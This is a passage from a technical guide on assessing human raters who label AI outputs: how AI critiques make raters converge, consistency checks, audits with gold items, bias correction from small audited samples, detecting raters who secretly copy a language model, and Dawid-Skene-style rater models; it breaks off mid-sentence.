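Real raters also converge on a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked raters which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York. In every condition, five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes as a line of text, as a line that also named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted in the form. The table gives the share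 of GPT-4's suggestions that the raters also chose.

| Raters who chose the suggested theme | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus was most common, at 38%, when the suggestions were already highlighted. Text suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a similar effect, with all five raters choosing 30% of them. These percentages cover only themes that a model suggested, so they measure movement towards the model's suggestions, not agreement on the excerpts as a whole.

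Other common signs of quality would not have revealed the change. Raters with suggestions felt more confident than raters without them and failed simple comprehension checks about as often. They didn't work faster, although they had an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

The suggestions also changed which themes raters found in the conversations. By majority vote, raters found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without help and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's text suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the majority of raters who had seen its suggestions.

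Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not tell whether the assisted labels were worse. Some raters may have recognised themes they would otherwise have missed. The participants were also crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might have resisted the suggestions more. But the higher agreement doesn't show whether the labels got better or worse, because good and bad suggestions would both have raised it.

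### Using agreement to approve a model

Developers also use agreement to decide whether a model can replace a human rater. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's rating and compares alpha before and after. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of them, alpha falls by less than 0.1 × (1 − α), a tenth of the human disagreement.

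Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no such test can detect errors that the model shares with the humans. In their simulations, however, a shared bias did little damage. They generated items with four possible labels and biased raters toward one wrong label on each item, so that a rater who made an error would pick it at least half the time. When the humans and the model shared this bias, the test passed 2% of the models that were noisier than the humans and 100% of those that were less noisy. When only the humans had the bias, it still passed 2% of the noisier models but only 91% of the less noisy ones, because some better models failed for not repeating the humans' mistakes. In that case, an older test wrongly passed 18% of the noisier models.

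A shared critique is a harder case than the simulated bias, because a misleading critique makes every rater who reads it more likely to err on the same item. The simulated bias affects which wrong label a rater picks, but each rater still errs independently.

Suppose the critic on the example panel is weaker, right only 60% of the time, and raters still copy it half the time. Their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, yet kappa between them rises from 0.16 to 0.33. If the critic replaces one of three raters, alpha falls from 0.16 to 0.11 when the raters are unassisted, but rises from 0.33 to 0.47 when they have seen its verdicts, even though the critic is less accurate than the person it replaced. Developers should therefore compare a model only with raters who have not seen its output.

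The test's tolerance grows with human disagreement, so even the fall from 0.16 to 0.11 would be within it. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05.

### Comparing agreement between groups

Developers can distinguish copying from better judgment by randomly assigning raters to groups and measuring agreement within and between the groups. One group works without help, and the other two see critiques of the same items, each from a different critic. The table gives the kappa that each comparison would produce on the example panel, first with the usual critic and then with the weaker one. These values hold if the two critics in a comparison are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes.

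| Pair of raters | Critics right 80% of the time | Critics right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both unassisted | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One assisted, one unassisted | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Both assisted, different critics | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both assisted, same critic | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The difference between the last two rows measures the effect of sharing a critic. It is 0.16 with the usual critic and 0.24 with the weaker one. If it were zero, a shared critique would add no shared errors beyond those any critique adds.

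Agreement between assisted and unassisted raters helps to show whether the assistance was useful. It rises from 0.16 to 0.20 when the critic improves the raters' accuracy and falls to 0.12 when the critic reduces it. High agreement among assisted raters is worrying if their agreement with unassisted raters falls. If all the agreement values are about the same, the critique probably had little effect on the labels.

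Agreement between assisted and unassisted raters can fall even when the critic helps. If the critic corrects mistakes common among unassisted raters, as the AI did in He and colleagues' lung-scan experiments, assisted raters become more accurate but disagree more with unassisted ones. Only items with known answers can show whether the critic helped or did harm.

Different models may make the same mistakes, which also weakens the comparison between critics. On the panel with the usual critics, kappa for raters who saw different critics is 0.25 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the critics' errors. If ρ is 0.5, kappa is 0.33, and the measured effect of sharing a critic shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08. Some shared errors are likely in practice. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 score of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against the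 unassisted majority. Two critiques sampled from one model would probably share even more errors.

These comparisons need a fair number of items. With 200 items and one pair of raters per item in each comparison, the standard error of the 0.16 difference is about 0.09, so the difference could easily go undetected. With 500 items, the standard error is about 0.06.

### Error or a difference in values

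Agreement on preferences is often low even without an AI tool. In the datasets Omar and colleagues collected, human alpha was 0.90 for rating how lonely the writer of a text was, but 0.28 for comparing chatbot answers and 0.12 for comparing AI-generated images. The people comparing images may have been careless or may have liked different pictures. One answer from each person is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but asking the same person again can help.

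Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adapt several checks from survey research:

- *repeat the question*: show the same item again later;
- *reframe it*: ask for the same judgment in different words;
- *reverse the order*: swap the positions of the two outputs.

The score for each check is the share of items on which the rater gives the same answer both times. For ratings out of 100, a developer can count answers within 15 points as the same. A rater who chooses between two outputs at random will score about 50%, and one who always picks the left output will score 0% when the two outputs swap places. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a rater who fails the repeat check may have no real opinion, while one who fails the reframing check may be forming a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

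The researchers applied the repeat and reframing checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and that 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading and had selected them for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.

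In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request reworded. These comparisons used only three pairs of requests, so the rate could be quite different for others.

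Assistance complicates these checks because seeing the same critique both times can make a rater look consistent. If an unassisted rater on the example panel judged each item afresh, the two answers would match 58% of the time. With the same critic's verdict on screen both times, they would match 70.5% of the time. Developers should therefore run the checks without the critique. They could also show the rater a different critique of the same outputs the second time. If the preference reverses with the critique, it is weak evidence of what the rater values.

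A rater can pass every check and still interpret the question differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values, even though clearer instructions might remove it.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which raters label what a sentence implies about its speaker. The original guidelines were brief, and raters in different languages interpreted them differently. After the team wrote more detailed rules and relabelled a sample, kappa between the old and new labels for the speaker's gender was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The sample deliberately included many disputed sentences,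 so these values exaggerate the change across the whole dataset. The team also had the raters judge each sentence before anyone considered the model's output, which kept their disagreements visible.

### When to keep the disagreement

When raters understand the criterion in the same way and answer consistently but still disagree, their disagreement is informative, so the developer should store every rater's label, not just the majority label. If the question has a correct answer, a split vote means that at least one rater is wrong. For example, when raters disagree about whether a program fails on an empty list, the developer can run it on one to find out.

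Removing inconsistent raters to reduce noise can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

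Excluding people who disagree with the majority is riskier still, because someone with a minority view can look like a poor rater. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different values, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed their test if the larger group dominated the pool. In a real dataset where 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when tested against the whole pool, but three of them narrowly failed when tested against only the Latinx raters.

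However, demographic groups are only a rough guide to values. In the same dataset, alpha ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 within the 13 groups and was 0.20 across all raters, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Researchers with demographic data therefore still need to check each rater's consistency.

Showing all raters the same critique can also hide real differences in taste before anyone has measured them. If the critique raises the share who prefer one answer from 75% to 95%, the reward model will learn a strong preference that many raters did not have.

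## Checking raters against known answers

Raters who copy the same wrong critique agree with one another, so agreement can't show whether assisted raters are right. To check, developers mix the ordinary work with gold items, whose correct answers are known from another source, and score each rater on the gold items.

### Running an audit

To audit raters, developers first need an answer key. If the output is a program, they can run it to see whether it works, although only on the inputs they try. They can also plant an error, such as a bug in a working program, so that they know exactly where the flaw is. For most other outputs, the key has to come from experts, who should label the items without seeing the critique.

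Checking raters on preferences takes more care, because many pairs of outputs have no clear winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner. They keep the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and suggest that experts then remove unsuitable ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs when they looked only at the tenth with the most certain predictions.

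The developer then hides the gold items among the others, because raters who recognise them may be careful only on those. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 people on Prolific who compared AI answers. Some checks were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear winner, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who passed every check were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who failed at least one. The difference was larger for the ordinary-looking checks, so those checks were better for identifying careful raters.

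Raters can also spot gold items through repetition. If 100 raters all see the same 40 gold items but only five see each ordinary item, two raters who compare notes will soon work out which items are checks. Giving each rater a different selection from a large pool makes this harder. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items, and warn that raters can exploit a smaller set.

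Every gold item a rater judges takes the place of an item that still needs a label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best compromise for raters who estimate quantities such as prices, each with a personal tendency to guess too high or too low. If a rater judges L items, of which k are gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

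(1 + 1/k) / (L − k).

More gold items give a better estimate of the rater's bias but leave fewer labels for everything else. The error is smallest when the number of gold items is close to the square root of the total number the rater judges, so a rater who judges 400 items should get about 20 gold ones. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to a little over 30. A method that also scores raters on their ordinary answers needs fewer gold items, but it can perform poorly if its assumptions about raters' errors are wrong, as they may be when raters share a critique. The square-root rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels.

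Twenty items are also too few to decide whether to keep a rater. Suppose the pass mark is 12 out of 20. A rater who is right 70% of the time would fail about 11% of the time, and a rater who tossed a coin would pass 25% of the time. With 100 items and a pass mark of 60, those figures drop to about 1% and 3%. If a rater fails one short audit, it makes sense to give them more gold items before doing anything else.

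The developer should also look at which items the rater missed. If good raters keep missing the same item, the answer key may be wrong. A rater who mainly misses items where the critique is wrong probably relies on it too much and may need different instructions or a different display. A rater who misses all kinds of items may need training, or may not be trying. If a second audit confirms the problem, the developer can stop sending work to that rater and have others relabel what the rater has judged since last passing an audit.

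### Why a random audit is weak for assisted raters

For assisted raters, the audit also has to measure q0, their accuracy where the AI is wrong. A random sample contains few such items. The example panel's critic is wrong on 20% of items, so an audit of 200 random items would include only about 40 with a wrong critique. The panel's q0 is 35%, and the 95% margin of error for one rater is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.148,

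or about 15 points either way. A margin of 5 points requires about 350 items with a wrong critique, and therefore about 1,750 random items. The same 200 items measure the rater's average accuracy to within 6 points, so the audit may look more precise than it is.

Pooling the raters helps if the developer only needs q0 for the group. Five raters who judge the same 40 items supply 200 judgments, which would narrow the margin to about 7 points on the example panel. Real critiques differ in how persuasive they are, and one very convincing critique could mislead all five raters, so the true margin would be wider.

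A random audit can also select the wrong raters. On the example panel, a rater who copied all the critic's verdicts without reading the output would score 80%, while a rater who ignored the critic would score 70%. With a pass mark of 75%, the developer would usually keep the first rater and reject the second, even though the first rater's labels add no information to the critic's verdicts.

### Planting wrong critiques

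Developers can avoid both problems by choosing gold items so that more of them come with a wrong critique. The table compares two audits of 200 items on the example panel.

| | Random items | Half with a wrong critique |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for q0 | ±15 points | ±9 points |
| Margin of error for average accuracy | ±6 points | ±6 points |
| Score of a rater who always copies | 80% | 50% |
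| Score of a rater who ignores the critic | 70% | 70% |

To estimate average accuracy from the second audit, the developer measures accuracy separately on the two halves and weights the results by their proportions in ordinary work, giving 0.8 × q1 + 0.2 × q0. This requires knowing the critic's error rate, which the developer can measure without raters on items with known answers.

The most realistic wrong critiques are the critic's own mistakes. A developer can run the critic on items with known answers and keep those it gets wrong. Finding 350 such critiques would still take about 1,750 answers, but raters would only need to see the 350. Asking a model to argue for the wrong verdict takes less work, but raters may find such a critique easier or harder to reject than a genuine mistake. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most typos but missed most figures that broke the reporting rules,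 so an audit that used only typos would have greatly overestimated how many errors they catch.

Raters may learn to spot planted critiques, especially if these have an unusual style or accompany unusually easy outputs. They may also start to distrust every critique, which would lower their accuracy where the critic is right. Keeping planted critiques rare limits this distrust. If they make up 5% of the example panel's work, the share of wrong critiques rises only from 20% to 24%. Beck and colleagues saw no noticeable rise in suspicion after early errors, but their task was very short.

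Liu, Cai and colleagues did not show their raters AI critiques, so we cannot tell from their results whether raters can distinguish planted critiques from real ones. A developer can test this by also keeping a small random audit. If raters reject planted wrong critiques much more often than the critic's ordinary mistakes on items of similar difficulty, they have probably learned to recognise the planted ones. Labels from planted items should stay out of the training data because the developer created those errors on purpose.

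### Correcting a large sample with a small one

An audit can also correct statistics calculated from labels that nobody checked. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. The method was intended for scientific uses, such as studies that rely on predicted protein structures, but it makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise, so labels from assisted raters can serve as the predictions.

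For an average, the estimator is

estimate = (average cheap label on unaudited items) − (average of cheap label minus correct label on audited items).

The second term measures how far the assisted raters' labels are off on average, and subtracting it removes their bias. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of outputs is flawed, and assisted raters call 32% of 10,000 unaudited outputs flawed. Experts then check another 400 outputs, chosen at random. The assisted raters had called 132 of these flawed, but the experts find only 100. The raters raised 44 false alarms and missed 12 flawed outputs, so they overcounted flawed outputs by 32 in 400, or 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 32% − 8% = 24%.

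The margin of error depends on how much the cheap labels' errors vary in the audit (a variance of 0.134) and how much the labels themselves vary in the large sample (0.218):

1.96 × √(0.134/400 + 0.218/10,000) = 0.037.

The result is 24%, give or take 3.7 points. The 400 expert labels alone would give 25%, give or take 4.2 points. The assisted labels alone would give a wrong estimate of 32%, though with a margin of only 0.9 points.

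A later version can do better by giving the cheap labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the formula with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average cheap label on unaudited items) + (average of correct label minus λ × cheap label on audited items).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the cheap labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. *PPI++* (2023) gives a way to choose λ from the data. In the example, the best value is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 24.4% with a margin of 3.2 points. Reaching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 710 items.

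The weight λ matters for raters like those on the example panel. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common and a single rater is right 75% of the time, the original formula is no more precise than the gold labels alone. With λ = 0.5, the cheap labels improve precision as much as collecting about a third more gold labels would. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of gold labels, and warns that treating cheap labels as gold leads to samples that are too small.

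Unlike a majority vote, this correction doesn't need raters to make independent mistakes. Even if every rater copied the same critique, the audit would measure the resulting bias. The audited items must be a random sample of the same work, so the developer can't simply add planted items to them. The method also works for other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients. It doesn't correct individual labels, so the developer in the example learns that about 24% of outputs are flawed but not which labels to change.

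### Monitoring and paying preference raters

Where tastes differ, a gold label may record only one expert's preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many items a developer must check to tell whether a preference rater is paying attention. In the paper's model, a rater considers some share of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest.

Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer the first output in every pair, and the expert's choices follow the same odds. A rater who is always careful will match the expert on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A rater who is careful on only 80% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest will match on 56.4%, because random choices match half the time. This 1.6-point difference is very hard to detect. On three of the four preference datasets Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would have needed between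 100 and 500 checked items per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of the work.

They propose a repeat check instead, like the one Ghafouri and colleagues describe. If a careful rater gives the same answer both times on 95% of repeated pairs, a rater who is careful 80% of the time and guesses otherwise will do so on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. The difference is now 9 points, because each rater is compared with their own taste instead of the expert's. As with the earlier checks, assisted raters should see the repeated pairs without the critique.

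Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared paying raters a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with paying them an amount that rises steadily with their score. They judged each scheme by how much value the developer loses compared with an ideal case in which it could observe quality directly. With n checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under rising pay. Going from 25 to 100 checked items would therefore cut the loss to about 42% of its former size under the bonus and to 25% under rising pay. With a bonus, a rater who is almost certain to pass can relax until passing becomes slightly doubtful, whereas rising pay rewards every additional careful answer.

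These are mathematical results, illustrated with simulations, about raters who dislike risk and weigh effort against money. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues, accuracy bonuses did little to stop people from accepting the AI's mistakes. People who find a wrong critique convincing may not realise they need to put in more effort. Paying raters for their scores on a random audit could even make this problem worse, because copying the example panel's critic earns a higher score than working alone.

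### Raters who secretly copy a language model

Raters may also consult an AI that the developer did not provide. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used language models for a summarising task. A multiple-choice label contains no writing style that could reveal this. Methods that score raters by their agreement with others, without known answers, also fail here because raters who copy the same model agree with one another. The researchers therefore measure agreement beyond what a model's own labels can explain. For yes-or-no labels, their method works as follows:

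1. The developer has a language model label the same items.
2. The developer sorts the items into groups by the model's label.
3. A rater gains a point for giving the same label as another rater on the same item, and loses a point if that label also matches the other rater's label on a different item from the same group.
4. The developer averages the points within each group and combines the groups according to their size.

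A rater who copies the model gives the same answer to every item in a group, so they match other raters as often on different items as on the same item, and their gains and losses cancel out. Raters who examine the outputs match more often on the same item because they respond to something in it that the model's label doesn't capture.

On the example panel, the critic's verdict can serve as the model's label. The table shows the average score when both raters in a pair behave the same way.

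| Behaviour of both raters | All items in one group | Items grouped by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the critic | 0.08 | 0.051 |
| Copy half the time | 0.205 | 0.013 |
| Always copy | 0.50 | 0 |

The grouping moves raters who always copy from the highest score to the lowest. The remaining differences are small, however. With 180 items per rater and one comparison partner per item, the standard error of an independent rater's score is about 0.05, as large as the expected score, so such a rater could easily score close to zero.

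The strongest guarantee in the paper covers even raters who work out an honest answer and then blend it with the model's. It requires that, after accounting for the developer's model labels, the copied labels be almost unrelated to one another and to the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement with five language models, including GPT-4, and it generally failed. Two answers from one model shared information that a third did not capture.

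A weaker condition is enough for raters who answer some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest. Two honest raters must share more information, beyond what is in the developer's model labels, than either two copiers or a copier and an honest rater do. This condition generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. If the developer doesn't know which model that is, it can calculate a score for each likely model and take the lowest.

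The researchers then replaced some raters in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is chance. On 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, the new method reached 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures, the alternatives fell to 0.45 or lower, so they scored cheaters above original raters more often than not. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the new method reached 0.85 to 0.94, and the best alternative was 0.01 to 0.02 behind.

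All the cheaters were simulated, and some of the original raters may have been cheating too, which would make any method look worse. The five models are also much weaker than current ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, any agreement among people that the model's labels don't explain may reflect shared mistakes. The score also can't distinguish secret copying from permitted help, since a rater who follows the developer's own critic half the time scores almost as low as a cheater. It can identify raters who add little to the critic, but a developer needs other evidence before accusing anyone of cheating.

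### When the answer key is unreliable

An audit depends on its answer key, and a key made with the critic's help will hide the critic's mistakes. Suppose the example panel's key comes from an expert who is right 90% of the time alone but copies the critic half the time. Measured against this key, the critic appears to be right on 87% of items instead of 80%. A rater who always copies the critic also scores 87%, while an independent rater who is actually right 70% of the time scores only 64%. Using a reward model to select gold items is also risky, because if its training labels came from raters who copied a critic, it may be most confident where they copied most. Experts should therefore check the selected items without seeing the critique or the reward model's score.

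Answer keys also go out of date. As the policy improves, it stops making the mistakes in the old gold items and makes new ones that may be harder to see. A new critic will make different mistakes from the old one, so planted critiques from the old critic no longer show how raters respond to the new critic's mistakes. A change in the instructions can also invalidate answers, as happened in Gao and colleagues' project at Duolingo. Developers can reduce the problem by regularly replacing part of the pool with recent outputs and critiques, and by having experts relabel older items whenever the instructions change.

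In some fields, experts disagree about the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence.

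Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experienced researchers would match the chosen labels 77% of the time. The scores behind that estimate may come from two different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both, but this was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs. The best AI model matched the labels 60% of the time, so labels written by a model would have been a poor substitute.

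Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In 17% of the cases the researchers discussed, one of them had misread the proposal. More often they had different expectations about how a technique would work (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, so agreement might be higher with more time.

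A pass mark that suits fact-checking would be unfair in such a field. With 40 gold items and a pass mark of 80%, a rater who matched the key as often as these researchers did would fail about 59% of the time. Developers could instead have several other experts answer the same gold items and base the pass mark on their scores. Filtering for confident answers also removes the contested cases, so a rater who passes has shown good judgment only on the clearer ones.

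## Estimating rater reliability without known answers

When known answers are scarce or disputed, a developer can still learn something about raters' reliability from their ratings. If two raters usually agree and a third agrees with neither, the third is probably the least reliable, as long as all three make their mistakes independently. A latent-annotator model applies this reasoning by estimating the unknown true labels together with each rater's error rates, which then determine how much each vote should count.

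### The best weight for each vote

Suppose for now that the developer knows every rater's accuracy. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that a rater with accuracy p should receive the weight

weight = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of the rater being right. The label with the larger total weight wins. As Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), the proof assumes that the two labels are equally common and that raters err independently. The first assumption is easy to relax, because a developer can estimate how common each label is. The second is the real restriction.

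If one rater who is right 90% of the time calls an output flawed and two who are each right 60% of the time call it sound, a majority vote would choose "sound". The weighted vote chooses "flawed" by 2.20 to 0.81, because the weights are log(9) = 2.20 for the first rater and log(1.5) = 0.41 for each of the others. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the first rater is right.

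A majority vote of these three would be right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the first rater alone. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the first rater. Six 60% raters would all have to disagree with the first rater to outvote them. The weaker votes still affect how sure the developer can be of the answer, which is 95% when both weaker raters agree with the first and 80% when both disagree.

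A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the label they chose. If everyone is equally accurate, all the weights are equal and a majority vote is optimal, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves. Weighting therefore can't improve on the 83.7% that the example panel's five raters reach without the critic.

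Extreme accuracy estimates cause problems. A rater who got all 20 gold items right would receive an infinite weight and overrule everyone else. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each rater's tally, which here gives a weight of log(21/1) = 3.04. For raters with very few checked answers, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse the simpler weight p − ½. This weight can't become infinite, but it gives experts too little weight, since a perfect rater would count only five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

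### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard way to estimate error rates from ratings alone dates from 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for medical records. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, set out the model with two kinds of unknown quantity:

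- the class prior d(k), which is the share of items whose true label is k;
- a confusion matrix for each rater m, whose entry A_m(j, k) is the probability that the rater answers j when the true label is k.

With the labels "flawed" and "sound", a rater's confusion matrix reduces to two numbers: the share of flawed outputs that the rater calls flawed, and the share of sound outputs that the rater calls flawed. The model can therefore distinguish a rater who misses flaws from one who raises false alarms, which it couldn't do with a single accuracy figure.

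The model also assumes that the raters are conditionally independent. The probability of all the ratings on one item is then

P(ratings) = sum over k of d(k) × A_1(answer of rater 1, k) × A_2(answer of rater 2, k) × …

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items. The best estimates are the priors and confusion matrices that make the likelihood as large as possible. Finding them would be simple if the labels were known, and finding the labels would be simple if the error rates were known. Dawid and Skene used an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two problems:

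1. *Estimate the labels.* For each item and each label k, multiply d(k) by the matching entry from every rater's confusion matrix. Divide by the total over all labels, so that the results add up to 1. Call the result q(k).
2. *Estimate the error rates.* Set A_m(j, k) to the sum of q(k) over the items where rater m answered j, divided by the sum of q(k) over all the items that rater m judged. Set d(k) to the average of q(k).

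The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. It can use the share of votes for each label as the first value of q. The table shows one full iteration for three raters and eight outputs, where F means "flawed" and S means "sound".

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Share of votes for "flawed" | Probability of "flawed" after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | F | F | F | 100% | 99% |
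| 3 | F | F | S | 67% | 92% |
| 4 and 5 | S | S | S | 0% | 2% |
| 6 and 7 | S | S | F | 33% | 13% |
| 8 | S | F | F | 67% | 78% |

The vote shares add up to four flawed outputs and four sound ones, so the class prior is 50%. Rater A called outputs 1, 2 and 3 flawed. Those three account for 1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67 of the four flawed outputs, so A's estimated rate of catching flaws is 67%. They also account for 0.33 of the four sound outputs, which gives a false-alarm rate of 8%. The same calculation gives B a catch rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, and C rates of 83% and 42%.

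These rates show how much evidence each vote provides. A "flawed" vote from A multiplies the odds that the output is flawed by 0.667 / 0.083 = 8. The factor is 5 for B but only 2 for C, who calls many sound outputs flawed. A "sound" vote divides the odds by 2.75 if it comes from A, by 5 from B and by 3.5 from C. For output 3, the odds of a flaw are 8 × 5 / 3.5 = 11.4, a probability of 92%. For output 8, they are 5 × 2 / 2.75 = 3.6, a probability of 78%. Both outputs had two votes to one for "flawed", but output 3 is more likely to be flawed because its "flawed" votes came from A and B, who are more reliable than C when they vote "flawed".

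Further iterations push these probabilities towards 0% and 100%. B sided with the majority on all eight outputs, so the algorithm ends up estimating B's error rate as zero, which eight outputs are too few to justify. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies such overfitting as a weakness of the model and proposes letting raters share all or part of a confusion matrix.

Overfitting gets worse with more possible labels. A fact-checking form with five possible answers requires estimating 20 free numbers per rater, and 30 judged sentences from a rater are too few to estimate them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a simpler one-coin model that gives each rater a single accuracy and spreads the mistakes evenly over the wrong labels. With two equally common labels, its first step is the log-odds vote with estimated accuracies in place of known ones.

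### What the main extensions add

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD, from 2009, gives each rater an ability and each item an easiness. In the notation of Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability × easiness),

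where easiness is always positive. A rater with an ability of 1.5 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 57% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. A mistake on a hard item therefore counts for less against the rater. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when some items are inherently harder than others, and Dawid-Skene when raters tend to confuse labels in one direction.

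In GLAD, a good rater's accuracy falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, but never below it. The model therefore can't account for errors that mislead most people, such as the figures that broke a reporting rule in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The older models used to score exams use a difference, sigmoid(ability − difficulty), instead of a product, which allows a good rater to do worse than chance on a hard item. Wullschleger and colleagues adapted these models to unknown labels. But if most raters make the same error, the model will usually still infer the wrong label.

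MACE (2013) is designed for careless raters. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct label or ignores the item and picks from a personal mix of favourite answers. For example, a rater who pays attention 60% of the time and otherwise clicks "sound" never calls a sound output flawed, so MACE treats their "flawed" labels as certain and gives little weight to their "sound" labels. With two labels, MACE can describe the same raters as Dawid-Skene, except those who do worse than chance. Its advantage is clearer with more labels. On the five-answer fact-checking form, it needs five numbers per rater, while Dawid-Skene needs 20. MACE suits short, easy tasks where inattention is the main problem. It is less suited to expert work, because experts who make mistakes have usually read the item.

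In 2010, Vikas Raykar and colleagues combined label estimation with training a classifier. The classifier predicts each item's label from its content, and that prediction replaces the class prior in the first step. The classifier is then retrained on the estimated labels. Suppose a program's only rater, who is right 80% of the time, calls it flawed. With a 50% prior, the probability of a flaw is 80%. If the classifier has learned that only 10% of similar programs are flawed, the probability drops to 31%. The classifier is most useful when each item has only one or two ratings. However, it can also learn a bias the raters share, such as a dislike of long answers, and reinforce it.

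For preference labels, Crowd-BT (2013) adds a reliability η for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

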